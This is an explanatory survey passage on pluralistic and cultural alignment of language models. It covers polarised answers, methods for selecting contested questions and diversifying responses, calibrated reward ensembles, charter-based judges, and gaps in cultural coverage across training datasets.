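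Length, tone and quality of argument can reveal which response is preferred, just as names can, so they should match too. Basing each pair on one respondent's answers also helps. Another Japanese respondent may reject the duty to care for parents, and the preferred response in her pair would be the one with the carer in Nagoya. *Oyakoko* then appears in both preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, as well as in both responses within each pair, so the word no longer predicts which response is preferred.

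## Contested questions and polarised answers

A dataset that includes two Japanese respondents with opposite views of *oyakoko* (filial piety) records a real disagreement, but the trained model still has to answer a daughter who asks for advice about her widowed father. If it tells nearly every such user to go home, its answers are much more uniform than Japanese opinion. Whether this is a failure depends on how opinion is divided and on what the developer wanted the model to do.

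### Three meanings of "polarised"

The word can describe three different problems, and fixing one may make another worse. The figures in the following illustration are invented.

A model can take one side where people split. Suppose 55% of a country's adults think the daughter should move back and 45% think she should not. A developer puts the question to the model 20 times, and 19 of the answers recommend moving back. With only two possible answers, the gap between model and public is the difference between two shares:

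$$|P_M(\text{yes}) - P_H(\text{yes})| = |0.95 - 0.55| = 0.40$$

On a question where 96% of people agree, such as whether she should visit her father in hospital, the model again says yes in 19 of 20 answers, and the gap is $|0.95 - 0.96| = 0.01$. The model gave the same answers both times, so nobody can tell from them alone whether they are polarised. Twenty samples are also few, since a model with a true yes rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100% could plausibly produce 19 out of 20.

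This gap is the total variation distance for two options. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which compares both distributions with their midpoint $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$d_{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and the two questions above score about 0.41 and 0.02.

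A model's answers can also swing to extremes when the named culture changes. Suppose 55% of people in one country favour moving back and 45% in another. A model that recommends it 95% of the time to users from the first country and 5% to users from the second turns a real difference of 10 percentage points into 90. It would still do very well on an accuracy test like the one Tan and colleagues used in Singapore, because it nearly always gives each country's most common answer.

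Finally, different models can take opposite sides. If one model recommends moving back in 19 of 20 answers and another in 1 of 20, their pooled answers split 50/50, only 5 percentage points from the public's 55/45 split. Averaging over models would hide almost all of this polarisation, even though each user normally talks to only one model.

Opposite leanings among models seem to be the less common problem, at least in English, where nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

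### Choosing the questions

A model would learn little about disagreement from a dataset of questions like the one about the hospital visit. Developers therefore need a way to find contested questions before they write any responses. For PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 remove the questions on which it predicted people would agree.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, use changes in a model's own answers as the signal. Their method, CultureSPA, has four steps:

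1. Llama 3 8B writes new multiple-choice questions modelled on 260 items from the World Values Survey. After filtering, 12,847 remain.
2. The same model answers each question once with no culture in the prompt, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. A program keeps a question for a country if naming that country changed the answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model to give the changed answer when the prompt names the country.

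The 18 countries give 231,246 question-country pairs, of which 62,127 passed step 3. For the other 73% or so, naming the country made no difference. Answers changed most often on questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy, and for Asian and African countries. They changed least for the United States, which suggests that the model's default answers were already close to those it associates with Americans.

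To test whether this selection helps, Xu and colleagues trained other models on the same number of examples chosen differently. Examples where the answer had *not* changed improved results for countries such as Canada and Britain but clearly worsened them for Asia and Africa. Randomly chosen examples helped across regions, but examples where it had changed worked best, especially for countries the original model had represented poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer the model gives regardless of the country is more likely to reflect its biases.

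Naming the country in the prompt gave an overall score of 66.22, and training raised it only slightly, to 67.29. The score is 100 minus a scaled distance between the model's answers and each country's most common ones. Scores fell slightly for four of the 18 countries, including China and Ethiopia. A Mistral model of similar size gained more, going from 61.7 to 65.6.

CultureSPA needs no new cultural data, but it relies on one small model both to select the questions that separate Ethiopians from everyone else and to predict how Ethiopians would answer them. The selection may also encourage the swings described above, because an answer qualifies only if it changes, and a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as one to "strongly disagree". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not use the size of the change.

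They did test whether countries with similar survey answers also got similar answers from the model. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.87 with prompting alone and 0.92 after training with a variant that also had the model compare cultures before answering. So the model improved at placing countries in relation to one another, but the correlation doesn't show whether it exaggerated the differences between them, because doubling every distance would leave the correlation unchanged.

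CultureSPA also misses questions that divide people within every country. A developer with survey data could look for these directly, using *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question with a share $p$ answering yes, this is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The following example, again with invented figures, compares entropy with the distance between two countries:

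| Question | Agree in A | Agree in B | Average entropy | Distance between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Selecting by entropy ranks question 1 first, whereas selecting by distance ranks it level with question 4, on which almost everyone agrees. If a model always gave each country's majority answer in these results, its answers to questions 2 and 3 would differ between the two countries, so CultureSPA could find those questions. It would probably discard question 1, where the results give no basis for answering differently for the two countries. Distance is the better criterion for a model that should adapt to a named country, while entropy is better for one that should present several views to any user.

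VISPA selects values rather than questions. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to each prompt from a pool of 31, which range from Schwartz's basic values to concepts such as karma and *ubuntu*. The system then shifts a model's internal activations towards each value in turn, without fine-tuning, and combines the resulting comments. Zheng and colleagues found that relevant values gave better results than six random ones. But a value can be relevant to a question on which people agree. Compassion is highly relevant to whether one should visit a sick father, for example, and hardly anyone disputes the answer.

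Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers used the model Qwen3-32B to label existing prompts by whether a person's ideology would shape the answer (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). The prompts flagged this way, together with prompts from PRISM and a collection meant to provoke toxic replies, made up a set of 72,698 controversial prompts, compared with 380,537 ordinary ones.

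The classifier agreed with 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time, so a much higher score for the classifier might mean little. Mistakes still matter, because a controversial prompt that the classifier misses goes to an ordinary reward model, which scores responses as if everyone agreed on what makes a good answer.

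*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test for contested rules in a document that governs a model's behaviour. A rule counts as contested only if people still disagree after informed discussion, if the disagreement belongs to a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals, and if it concerns what ought to happen rather than a fact that evidence could settle. Whether children have a duty to house their parents could therefore be contested, but whether nursing-home residents die sooner could not. The test requires people to meet and deliberate, so it would be far too slow for tens of thousands of prompts, but a carefully chosen set of prompts judged this way could still be used to check an automatic classifier.

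### Making the responses differ

A contested prompt is of little use if every response takes the same side. If all four of a model's responses recommend hiring a carer, a person who wants the daughter to go home can only choose the least bad one, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference for one way of recommending carers.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, on subjects such as writing and travel. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four model-written responses to each, in their own language (Indians could see Hindi or English). The researchers had curated three of the responses so that two represented opposite poles of a value dimension and one was balanced.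 The fourth was an unedited answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

Most of the requests concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, secular-rational versus traditional values and self-expression versus survival values. Choosing the secular response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the traditional one 0, and a person's position was the average of their scores. The main analysis excluded choices of the unedited answer. The 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests. A GPT-4o judge placed each answer on the same scale by comparing it with the balanced response. On the curated responses, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

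In every country, participants' positions clustered around the middle but spread into all four corners of the map. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people's positions were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The method probably accounts for part of the difference in spread. A person's position is an average of perhaps seven choices per dimension, while a model's is an average of its answers to all the relevant requests, about three times as many. People would therefore look more scattered even if they and the models had identical preferences. The difference in averaging cannot explain why the models are all in the same corner.

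For preference data, the important question is whether a set of four responses contains each kind of value. When models wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. If every request had the same chance $q$ of producing a traditional response, 15% would imply

$$1 - (1-q)^4 = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.04$$

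At that rate, a developer would need about 23 responses per request for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response, and more if some requests almost never produce one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random word choices can still express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues asked for four responses in a single prompt, which begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of survival values rose to 53%, and coverage of traditional values reached 60%, though that still left 40% of the sets without a traditional response. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because each response makes others of the same kind less likely in that set. The prompt doesn't mention tradition or survival, so the models evidently could produce such responses but rarely did so by default.

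To find out whether the extra variety helps training, they took PRISM's opening prompts and compared three sets of candidate responses:

- Llama 3.3 70B's responses, sampled independently;
- PRISM's original responses, from 21 models;
- Llama 3.3 70B's responses, sampled with negative correlation.

A GPT-4o judge chose the response that best expressed a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then tried to move two Llama models towards that value with four methods, including DPO. When trained on either of the independently sampled sets, the models beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance. When trained on negatively correlated responses, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Responses from one model asked for variety were therefore more useful than responses from 21 models asked separately. Training towards secular values and self-expression also worked better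 with these responses, although the models already favoured those values, presumably because the data now contained responses to reject.

The same judge chose the training responses and scored the results. This is reasonable for comparing the three sets of candidates, since the judge's errors affect all of them. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to give answers that the judge rates as traditional, which may differ from the answers traditional people in Brazil or India would choose. The judge matched human labels on 78% to 86% of a small test set from PRISM.

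People made every choice in the published dataset, Community Alignment, but the responses are synthetic. The 3,603 annotators live in the same five countries, and the researchers paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They chose among four responses per turn, wrote some of the opening prompts and all the later ones, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. In the opening turn, three of the responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In the experiment on PRISM's prompts, models supplied both the responses and the choices.

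At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so their judgements can be used to estimate how people split on a question. A single choice in PRISM, by contrast, could come from either side of a 55–45 split.

### One side for each culture

Even with good prompts and varied responses, a developer has to decide what the model should learn to prefer. The simplest target is one answer for each culture. CultureSPA trains on a single answer per question and country, as CultureLLM did with survey averages. This suits questions where 95% of one country agrees and 95% of another disagrees. But if the split is 55/45 in one country and 45/55 in the other, a model that learns this target perfectly will always give one answer for the first country and the opposite answer for the second.

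PLURAL's pairs contain both sides in roughly the proportions of its respondents, but DPO still fits one score per response to all of them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest training several reward functions instead, each with its own consistent view. Let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. If reward function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to one, the corresponding share of reward functions is

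$$\hat{p} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the reward function prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if $(\hat{p} - p^*)^2$ is small on average.

A single reward function can only make $\hat{p}$ equal to 0 or 1. On the question that splits people 55/45, its lowest possible error is $(1 - 0.55)^2 \approx 0.20$, which it achieves by ranking the majority's answer higher. Two reward functions with equal weights and opposite rankings make $\hat{p} = 0.5$ and reduce the error to 0.0025. On the 96/4 question, one reward function has an error of only 0.0016, so adding another would help little.

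The number of reward functions can stay small. If a developer draws $k$ people at random and gives each a reward function that matches their preferences, the expected error is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five people are enough to keep the expected error to 0.01 or less, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that are far from almost everyone's preferences without losing much calibration. In their experiments, collections trained with a practical approximation had lower error than the best possible single reward function.

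The developer then trains a separate version of the language model with each reward function. The developer can show users all the versions' answers, let users choose a version, or pick one at random according to its weight. These options correspond, in order, to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The method does not need a record of who made each choice, which protects annotators' privacy but means it can't identify a country's views in a pooled dataset. A developer would have to calibrate each country separately.

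Several judgements of the same pair give a more precise estimate of how people are split. If $p^*$ is the true share who prefer one answer, the share observed among $n$ annotators has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/n$. On a 55/45 question, this is about 0.25 with one annotator and 0.025 with ten. A prompt that ten or more people judged in Community Alignment is therefore much more informative than a prompt judged by one person.

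### Several views in one answer

A model could describe several sides of a contested question instead of choosing one. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train small models to do this without an instruction in the prompt. Each response lists several views with a short explanation of each, then gives the user a summary.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and makes those above the group's average more likely. A response's score $S$ has three parts:

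$$S = w_C\, C + w_U\, U + F$$

Coverage, $C$, is the share of a set of reference views that the response includes. Uniqueness, $U$, is the share of the response's listed views that are distinct from one another. With weights $w_C$ and $w_U$, coverage contributes at most 1.5 and uniqueness at most 0.3. Correct formatting, $F$, contributes at most 0.2.

Suppose there are five reference views on the widowed father, and the response also lists five. Three of the response's views are different ways of saying that duty comes first, and the other two are that siblings should share the work and that paid care is acceptable. A simple similarity test might match the three versions of duty to three different references, because they use many of the same words. Fu and colleagues prevent this by matching a listed view to a reference only if each is the other's closest counterpart, and by allowing each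 to be matched only once. This response then gets 3/5 for coverage and 3/5 for uniqueness. Without the rule, one model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

Removing the uniqueness reward barely affected coverage, but responses kept getting longer during training. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a way to raise coverage with more text rather than more ideas. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage was worse, reducing the score on those questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

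The table shows averages on two tests. In Fu and colleagues' own test, a classifier estimates how far a response supports each reference view. In OP-Bench, an outside benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges how well a response represents different opinions on social and political questions.

| Model | Own test (0–100) | OP-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
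| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model easily beats GPT-5.4 on the paper's own test, probably in part because it learned how the dataset's reference views are written, which GPT-5.4 had no chance to do. On OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead, although training brought the small model close to much larger ones.

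The references are also synthetic. They come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations for which a language model wrote the relevant values and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may favour the values of majority groups. An answer gets no credit for including a view that the model did not generate, even if many people in Malaysia hold that view.

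Coverage does not account for how common a view is. On the hospital visit, where 96% agree, a response that gives both sides equal space gets full marks but misrepresents public opinion. The same format would be fair on the 55/45 question. Using value surveys to set a minimum level of support, as Sorensen and colleagues suggested, would address this. Stating each view's approximate support would help even more.

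VISPA offers a way to compare this kind of training with methods that leave the main model unchanged. In its general-purpose tests with Llama 2 13B, VISPA covered 30.3% of the reference values in its Overton setting, compared with 30.0% for role-play prompts. It matched the spread of opinion much better, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.25 compared with 0.38 for the prompts. A method can therefore clearly improve one kind of pluralism while barely affecting another.

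### A published charter and a judge

The Apertus developers wrote a set of rules for how the model should respond, the Swiss AI Charter, and trained it on responses that follow them. They did not try to reproduce any distribution of opinion on controversial topics. The charter's 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The article on resolving value conflicts calls for handling trade-offs openly.

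The training data for these topics are almost entirely synthetic apart from the prompts. Five models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote responses, playing characters from PersonaHub or a persona based on the charter, and an early version of Apertus added ten more per prompt. Qwen3-32B then read the charter and rated each response from 1 to 9. Rather than accept one number, Hernández-Cano and colleagues averaged over the probabilities that the judge gave to each:

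$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\, p_k$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the response's score is the weighted average, 7.1. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring responses in pairs to rank them more precisely.

The training algorithm, QRPO, doesn't need preference pairs. It ranks each response against the ten responses the early Apertus generated for the same prompt. A response that scores at least as high as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8.

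Anyone can read a charter and object to a particular clause, which is an advantage over a label such as "preferred by Swiss people". The developers also asked 163 residents of Switzerland whether they agreed with the charter, and about 88% of them passed an attention check. Across the 11 articles, an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion said that chatbots should always or usually follow the principle. The average is 90.8% when neutral answers are included in the total. Support was lowest, at 92.6% of those with an opinion, for an article on not giving advice that requires a professional licence.

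Such high agreement is easier to reach on general principles than on how to apply them. People who disagree about the widowed father can all accept that a chatbot should handle trade-offs openly, and nobody in this survey saw how the model would apply that principle to him. The researchers also recruited only a small sample, through Prolific and a university laboratory. In a separate task, respondents ranked resolving value conflicts among the less important principles, below accurate facts and preventing harm, although it is the principle most relevant to contested questions.

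The evaluation of the judge leaves a similar gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to make good responses progressively worse, then tested whether the judge's scores reflected the decline. This shows whether the judge can detect a bad answer, but not whether it scores two well-written answers from opposite sides equally. They also used Qwen3-32B to classify prompts as controversial and write some of the responses, so a political lean in that model could affect the selection of prompts, the candidate responses and the scores. A simple test would be to give the judge matched responses, one for each side of a Swiss referendum, and compare the ratings.

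Beltoft and colleagues recommend that a charter record disagreements as well as agreements, by marking each provision as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a note of which group supports it and why. They say the same committee should write every version, because a separate team might produce weaker minority versions. An underdetermined provision leaves a question open until someone knows where the model will operate, for example when two countries' privacy laws conflict.

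In a preference dataset, this could prevent a judge from marking an answer down just because it follows the minority version. A response that recommends paid care could score as highly as one that recommends going home, if both versions appear in the charter. Beltoft and colleagues have not trained a model this way. They tested only the charter-writing process, in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. More than 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs, even when 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. This result depends on giving half the committee's seats to developers who are assumed to be honest, which raises the question of who may set the values. The simulation also labels every provision as harmful or harmless in advance, but contested provisions have no such label.

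### When taking no side is better

Beltoft and colleagues see three reasonable ways for a model to handle a contested provision. It can present the range of views, use the main version by default and offer the others where they apply, or abstain and refer the user to a person. They think abstaining is often right for important decisions in public services. For example, a council worker might ask whether an old man's daughter should look after him before the council pays for care. If the model recommends this in 19 of 20 such cases, it is in effect making policy. An official who answers to the public should decide, and the model can help by explaining the law and the costs.

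A similar argument for neutrality applies outside government. When people split 55/45, a developer can hardly justify giving every user the majority's answer. If the model has no information about the daughter's values, it can set out the considerations and ask what matters most to her.

But neutrality has drawbacks too, as the CulturePark participants' complaints about GPT-4 suggest. A user who has already said that she puts duty first wants help arranging the move and would find a survey of other people's opinions tiresome. Uneven refusals can also favour one side. If a model discusses career plans but declines to discuss religious duties, secular users get advice and religious ones do not.

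The usual measures of polarised output handle neutral answers badly. Suppose a model declines to take a side in 18 of 20 answers and recommends moving back in the other two. If the evaluator drops the 18 neutral answers, the model appears to recommend moving back every time, and its gap from the public's 55/45 split is 0.45. That is larger than the 0.40 gap for the model that took the same side 19 times. Evaluators should therefore report the share of neutral answers and refusals separately before comparing the remaining answers with public opinion.

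Zhang and colleagues' scale includes balanced answers, but averaging the answers creates a similar ambiguity. A participant who always chose the balanced response has a position of 0.5, and so does one who split their choices evenly between the secular and traditional responses. The cluster in the middle of the map could therefore consist of people who like balance, people who take different sides on different questions, or both. How often participants chose the balanced response on each question would be better evidence of how much neutrality people want from a model.

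## What the data leave out

A model can present several sides of a contested question only if its training data contained them. Web text, which makes up most of the training data, probably supplies the widest range of views. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of instructions, preferences and worked reasoning, and cultural content makes up a smaller share of these sets than of web text.

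### From web text to reasoning data

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere's research lab, measured that share. It used the model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, task, country and type of cultural content. The types are knowledge (such as festivals), preferences (moral and political attitudes), dynamics (how to behave in a situation), bias (stereotypes) and a general category for looser references, such as a price in rupees.

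The table shows four datasets from successive stages of training. CulturaX is web text, Dolci Instruct is instruction data, UltraFeedback is preference data with AI feedback, and OpenThoughts is data for training reasoning.

| Dataset | Cultural share, all subjects | Humanities and arts only | All subjects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | 65.0% | 88% | 51% |
| Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 49% | 20% |
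| UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 36% | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% | 8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but in the first column UltraFeedback has a larger share than Dolci, mostly because mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged prompts in Dolci and only 4% of those in UltraFeedback. The share does fall at every stage in the humanities.

The last column is a calculation from their figures that removes the effect of subject. It gives every dataset UltraFeedback's mix of subjects:

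$$\text{adjusted share} = \sum_d w_d\, c_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the proportion of UltraFeedback's prompts in subject $d$, and $c_d$ is the cultural share within that subject in each dataset. The adjusted shares fall at every stage, but Dolci and UltraFeedback are now almost equal, and the large drop comes right after web text. The figure for OpenThoughts is rough because that dataset has only 73 humanities prompts.

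Part of the large drop may come from the tagging. Sahu and colleagues tagged entire web documents, up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the prompts in the later datasets. A long document has more chances to mention something cultural. If 5% of short passages did so, the probability that a document of 20 such passages contains at least one mention would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, even if the document were no more cultural per page. The tagger classified each item as a whole, so the real effect is probably smaller.

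ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with AI systems, is a fairer comparison because its tags, too, cover only what users wrote. About 24% of its prompts have cultural content. The shares in UltraFeedback and Dolci are lower, but the gap is much smaller than the one with web text. Datasets that people wrote with culture in mind have far higher shares, with 50% in PRISM and 68% in the Aya dataset, whose prompts came from a large multilingual community of contributors.

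Tagging only prompts could also miss much of what matters in a dataset about values, such as PLURAL. A daughter who asks whether to move back in with her widowed father may mention no country or custom, so a tagger could easily mark her question as having no cultural content, even though the two responses to it may express opposite values.

Elsewhere, the definition of "cultural" is broad. The tagging instructions give a Russian-to-Korean translation as an example of general culture, and 95% of translation requests received a cultural tag. Translation requests make up about 251,000 of the 889,000 cultural prompts (28%) in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM. Across all the datasets, general culture and factual knowledge were the largest categories, leaving a smaller share for preferences and social situations.

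People also disagreed about what counts as cultural. For each of seven languages or scripts, three native speakers labelled prompts from Aya. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha for the cultural categories ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Alpha for whether a prompt involved a particular location was above 0.7 in all but Korean. The tagger's agreement with the annotators' majority label on culture ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. With labels this uncertain, a different set of annotators might eliminate the gap between Dolci's 12% and UltraFeedback's 18%, but almost certainly not the one between 65% and 0.8%.

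No study appears to measure web text and purpose-built synthetic preference pairs on the same scale. UltraFeedback comes closest because AI systems supplied its feedback, but it is a general-purpose dataset, and Sahu and colleagues did not tag its responses. Applying their tags to PLURAL's prompts would be easy, but a useful comparison would also require judging which values the responses express, and people would probably disagree about that at least as much as they do about the tags.

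A low share of cultural prompts is not always a fault, since a dataset for teaching mathematics should mostly contain mathematics. What a model learns also depends on the number of examples, and Dolci's 12% amounts to about 180,000 cultural prompts, compared with 11,000 in UltraFeedback. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much cultural data a model needs, or how much cultural knowledge later training erases.

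### What the tags did for benchmark scores

Sahu and colleagues also tried to use the tags to improve Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 of Dolci's English prompts into the model's other languages, producing 3.1 million examples.

In the first experiment, the finished version of Tiny Aya was trained further on only the 15% of examples with a cultural tag. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5.0 on a mathematics test. Filtering a general dataset for cultural examples was evidently a poor substitute for collecting cultural data on purpose.

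The second method kept all the examples and added the tags to them as markers. Each marker appears after the prompt and again before the answer, and training hides many of them at random so that the model learns to supply them itself. The resulting model scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd and 6.0 points higher on BBQ, a test of social bias, than an unfinished Tiny Aya trained on the same examples without markers. It scored 1.0 point lower on BLEnD. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports the gains but not the drop on BLEnD.

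The eight-point gain also depends on how the model takes the test:

| NormAd questions | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Many languages, answer only | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Many languages, reasoning first | 68.6% | 64.7% |
| English, answer only | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| English, reasoning first | 70.6% | 66.9% |

The markers make the model perform worse when it reasons before answering. Writing them may work as a short reasoning step, which is useful only when the model has no other. The markers also included the subject, task, language and country, so the experiment cannot show whether the cultural ones helped. All the scores come from single runs.

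### Text for every region, in very unequal amounts

A large share of web text may be cultural even if little of it is about a particular place. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) examined this using FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections with a total of 30.9 billion web documents. They inferred each document's country from its web address, which worked for 26% of documents. For each combination of language and country, they grouped a sample of documents into topics and assigned each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, which include knowledge, artefacts and several kinds of values.

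The 19 world regions and 14 categories give 266 combinations. Each had at least 50 documents, which is a very low threshold in a collection of billions, and the number of documents varied more than a hundredfold between combinations.

Of the combinations of language, country and category, 7.7% had neither enough text nor any benchmark to test a model on. Chichewa in Malawi had 546 documents, compared with 1.33 billion for British English. It averaged 39 documents per category and fell short in all 14 categories.

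A developer who cuts back English to make a dataset more diverse could accidentally remove regions where much of the web text is in English. In an earlier version of the analysis, the Caribbean seemed to be missing altogether. Al Ghussin and colleagues traced this to a sample that had reduced English, the language of much of the region's web text, about fiftyfold.

Text from a country isn't necessarily written by its people. In about a third of the language-country combinations, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 combinations, all of them came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a page farm filled with machine translations.

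The category labels are weak too. Two people who assigned topics to the 14 categories had a kappa of only 0.25, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answer on 22% of topics. When the researchers simulated errors at that rate 1,000 times, every region still had some text in every category each time. The labels are much less reliable for identifying which categories have little text in a given region.

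Benchmarks were missing for 56 of the 266 combinations, mostly in the Caribbean, Central America, Central Asia and Middle Africa. Of those 56, 18 concerned values. A developer could create synthetic data for one of these combinations but would have no existing benchmark for checking whether it had helped.

### More languages do not bring balance

To test whether adding languages would fill the gaps, Sahu and colleagues added the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of countries in the data kept rising, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off.

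Adding languages to a dataset does not necessarily raise its share of cultural examples, because the overall share is an average of each language's share, weighted by how many examples each language has. If 12% of the English examples and 12% of the Swahili examples are cultural, adding Swahili leaves the total at 12%. Translation almost guarantees this result, because a question about cooking a Thanksgiving turkey is still about Thanksgiving in Telugu. Aya has both many languages and a high cultural share because its contributors wrote new prompts instead of translating old ones.

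Nor does a language represent all the countries that speak it. These are the most frequent locations in CulturaX's cultural documents:

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain, 31.5% | Mexico, 13.5% | Argentina, 12.5% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74.1% | Portugal, 10.7% | United States, 1.3% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 18.7% | Saudi Arabia, 10.8% | Morocco, 5.7% |
| English | United States, 18.1% | India, 8.3% | United Kingdom, 4.5% |

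Spain has more than twice Mexico's share of the Spanish data, although Mexico has well over twice as many people. The top five locations for Portuguese include the United States, Spain and France but not Angola or Mozambique, so a developer who adds Portuguese data mainly adds data from Brazil.

Al Ghussin and colleagues found that documents from countries with a common language also differ in topic. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the mix of topics between pairs of countries, and between random halves of a single country's documents as a baseline. The distance was 0.079 between Egypt and Morocco and 0.071 between Indian and American English, but nearly always below 0.002 between random halves. Because the labels are weak, these results are good evidence that the countries differ but poor evidence of how they differ.

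The ranking of countries depends on how researchers sample languages. India was the most frequent location in CulturaX's cultural documents, while Africa, South America and North America each had only one country in the top 50. Sahu and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents for each language except English, which favours a country with many written languages of its own over a continent that mostly uses Spanish and Portuguese. This cannot fully explain India's rank, since India also came first in Dolci, which they sampled differently.

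### The nine countries that vanished

Generating synthetic data can remove groups that were in the source data. AIthropology Lab's *Sweden · When the infrequent disappears from the model* (August 2026) reported that nine countries had disappeared from a synthesised population. The claim comes from an experiment that Ericka Johnson and Saghi Hajisharif published in 2024. *The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) also describes the experiment.

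Researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make synthetic copies of a table of adults from the 1990 US census. In a GAN, one network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can do well by producing only common kinds of record, a failure known as mode collapse. The original table included people born in 40 countries, but one of the first synthetic copies included only 31 of those countries. The nine missing countries had very few people in the original. One of the GANs, designed to improve fairness, also tended to lose rare cases.

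The researchers adjusted the GANs so that the rare cases survived, but only because they had looked for them. They then found errors that checking each column separately would have missed. The original data had one person recorded as both female and a husband, while a synthetic version had 259. The original also included widowed women in technical support, but the copy had none, even though its overall age distribution looked about right.

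The experiment used tables of census categories, and its generators were not language models, so it gives little evidence of how often a model writing preference pairs would drop a group. It does suggest checking combinations of traits, because a dataset could have the right number of older Malaysians and the right number of Christian Malaysians but no older Christian Malaysians.

### Countries and people outside the sample

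In survey-based preference data, a group can vanish before the generator has written anything. PLURAL drew 100 respondents per country and matched them on sex, age and education, but not on religion or ethnicity. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the chance that a simple random sample of 100 contains none of its members is

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

A random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and about a 5% chance for a group that makes up 3%. Adjusting the generator cannot recover people the sample missed. If the sample includes one member of the smaller group, that person's answers shape every pair that represents the group, roughly 205 out of 20,500.

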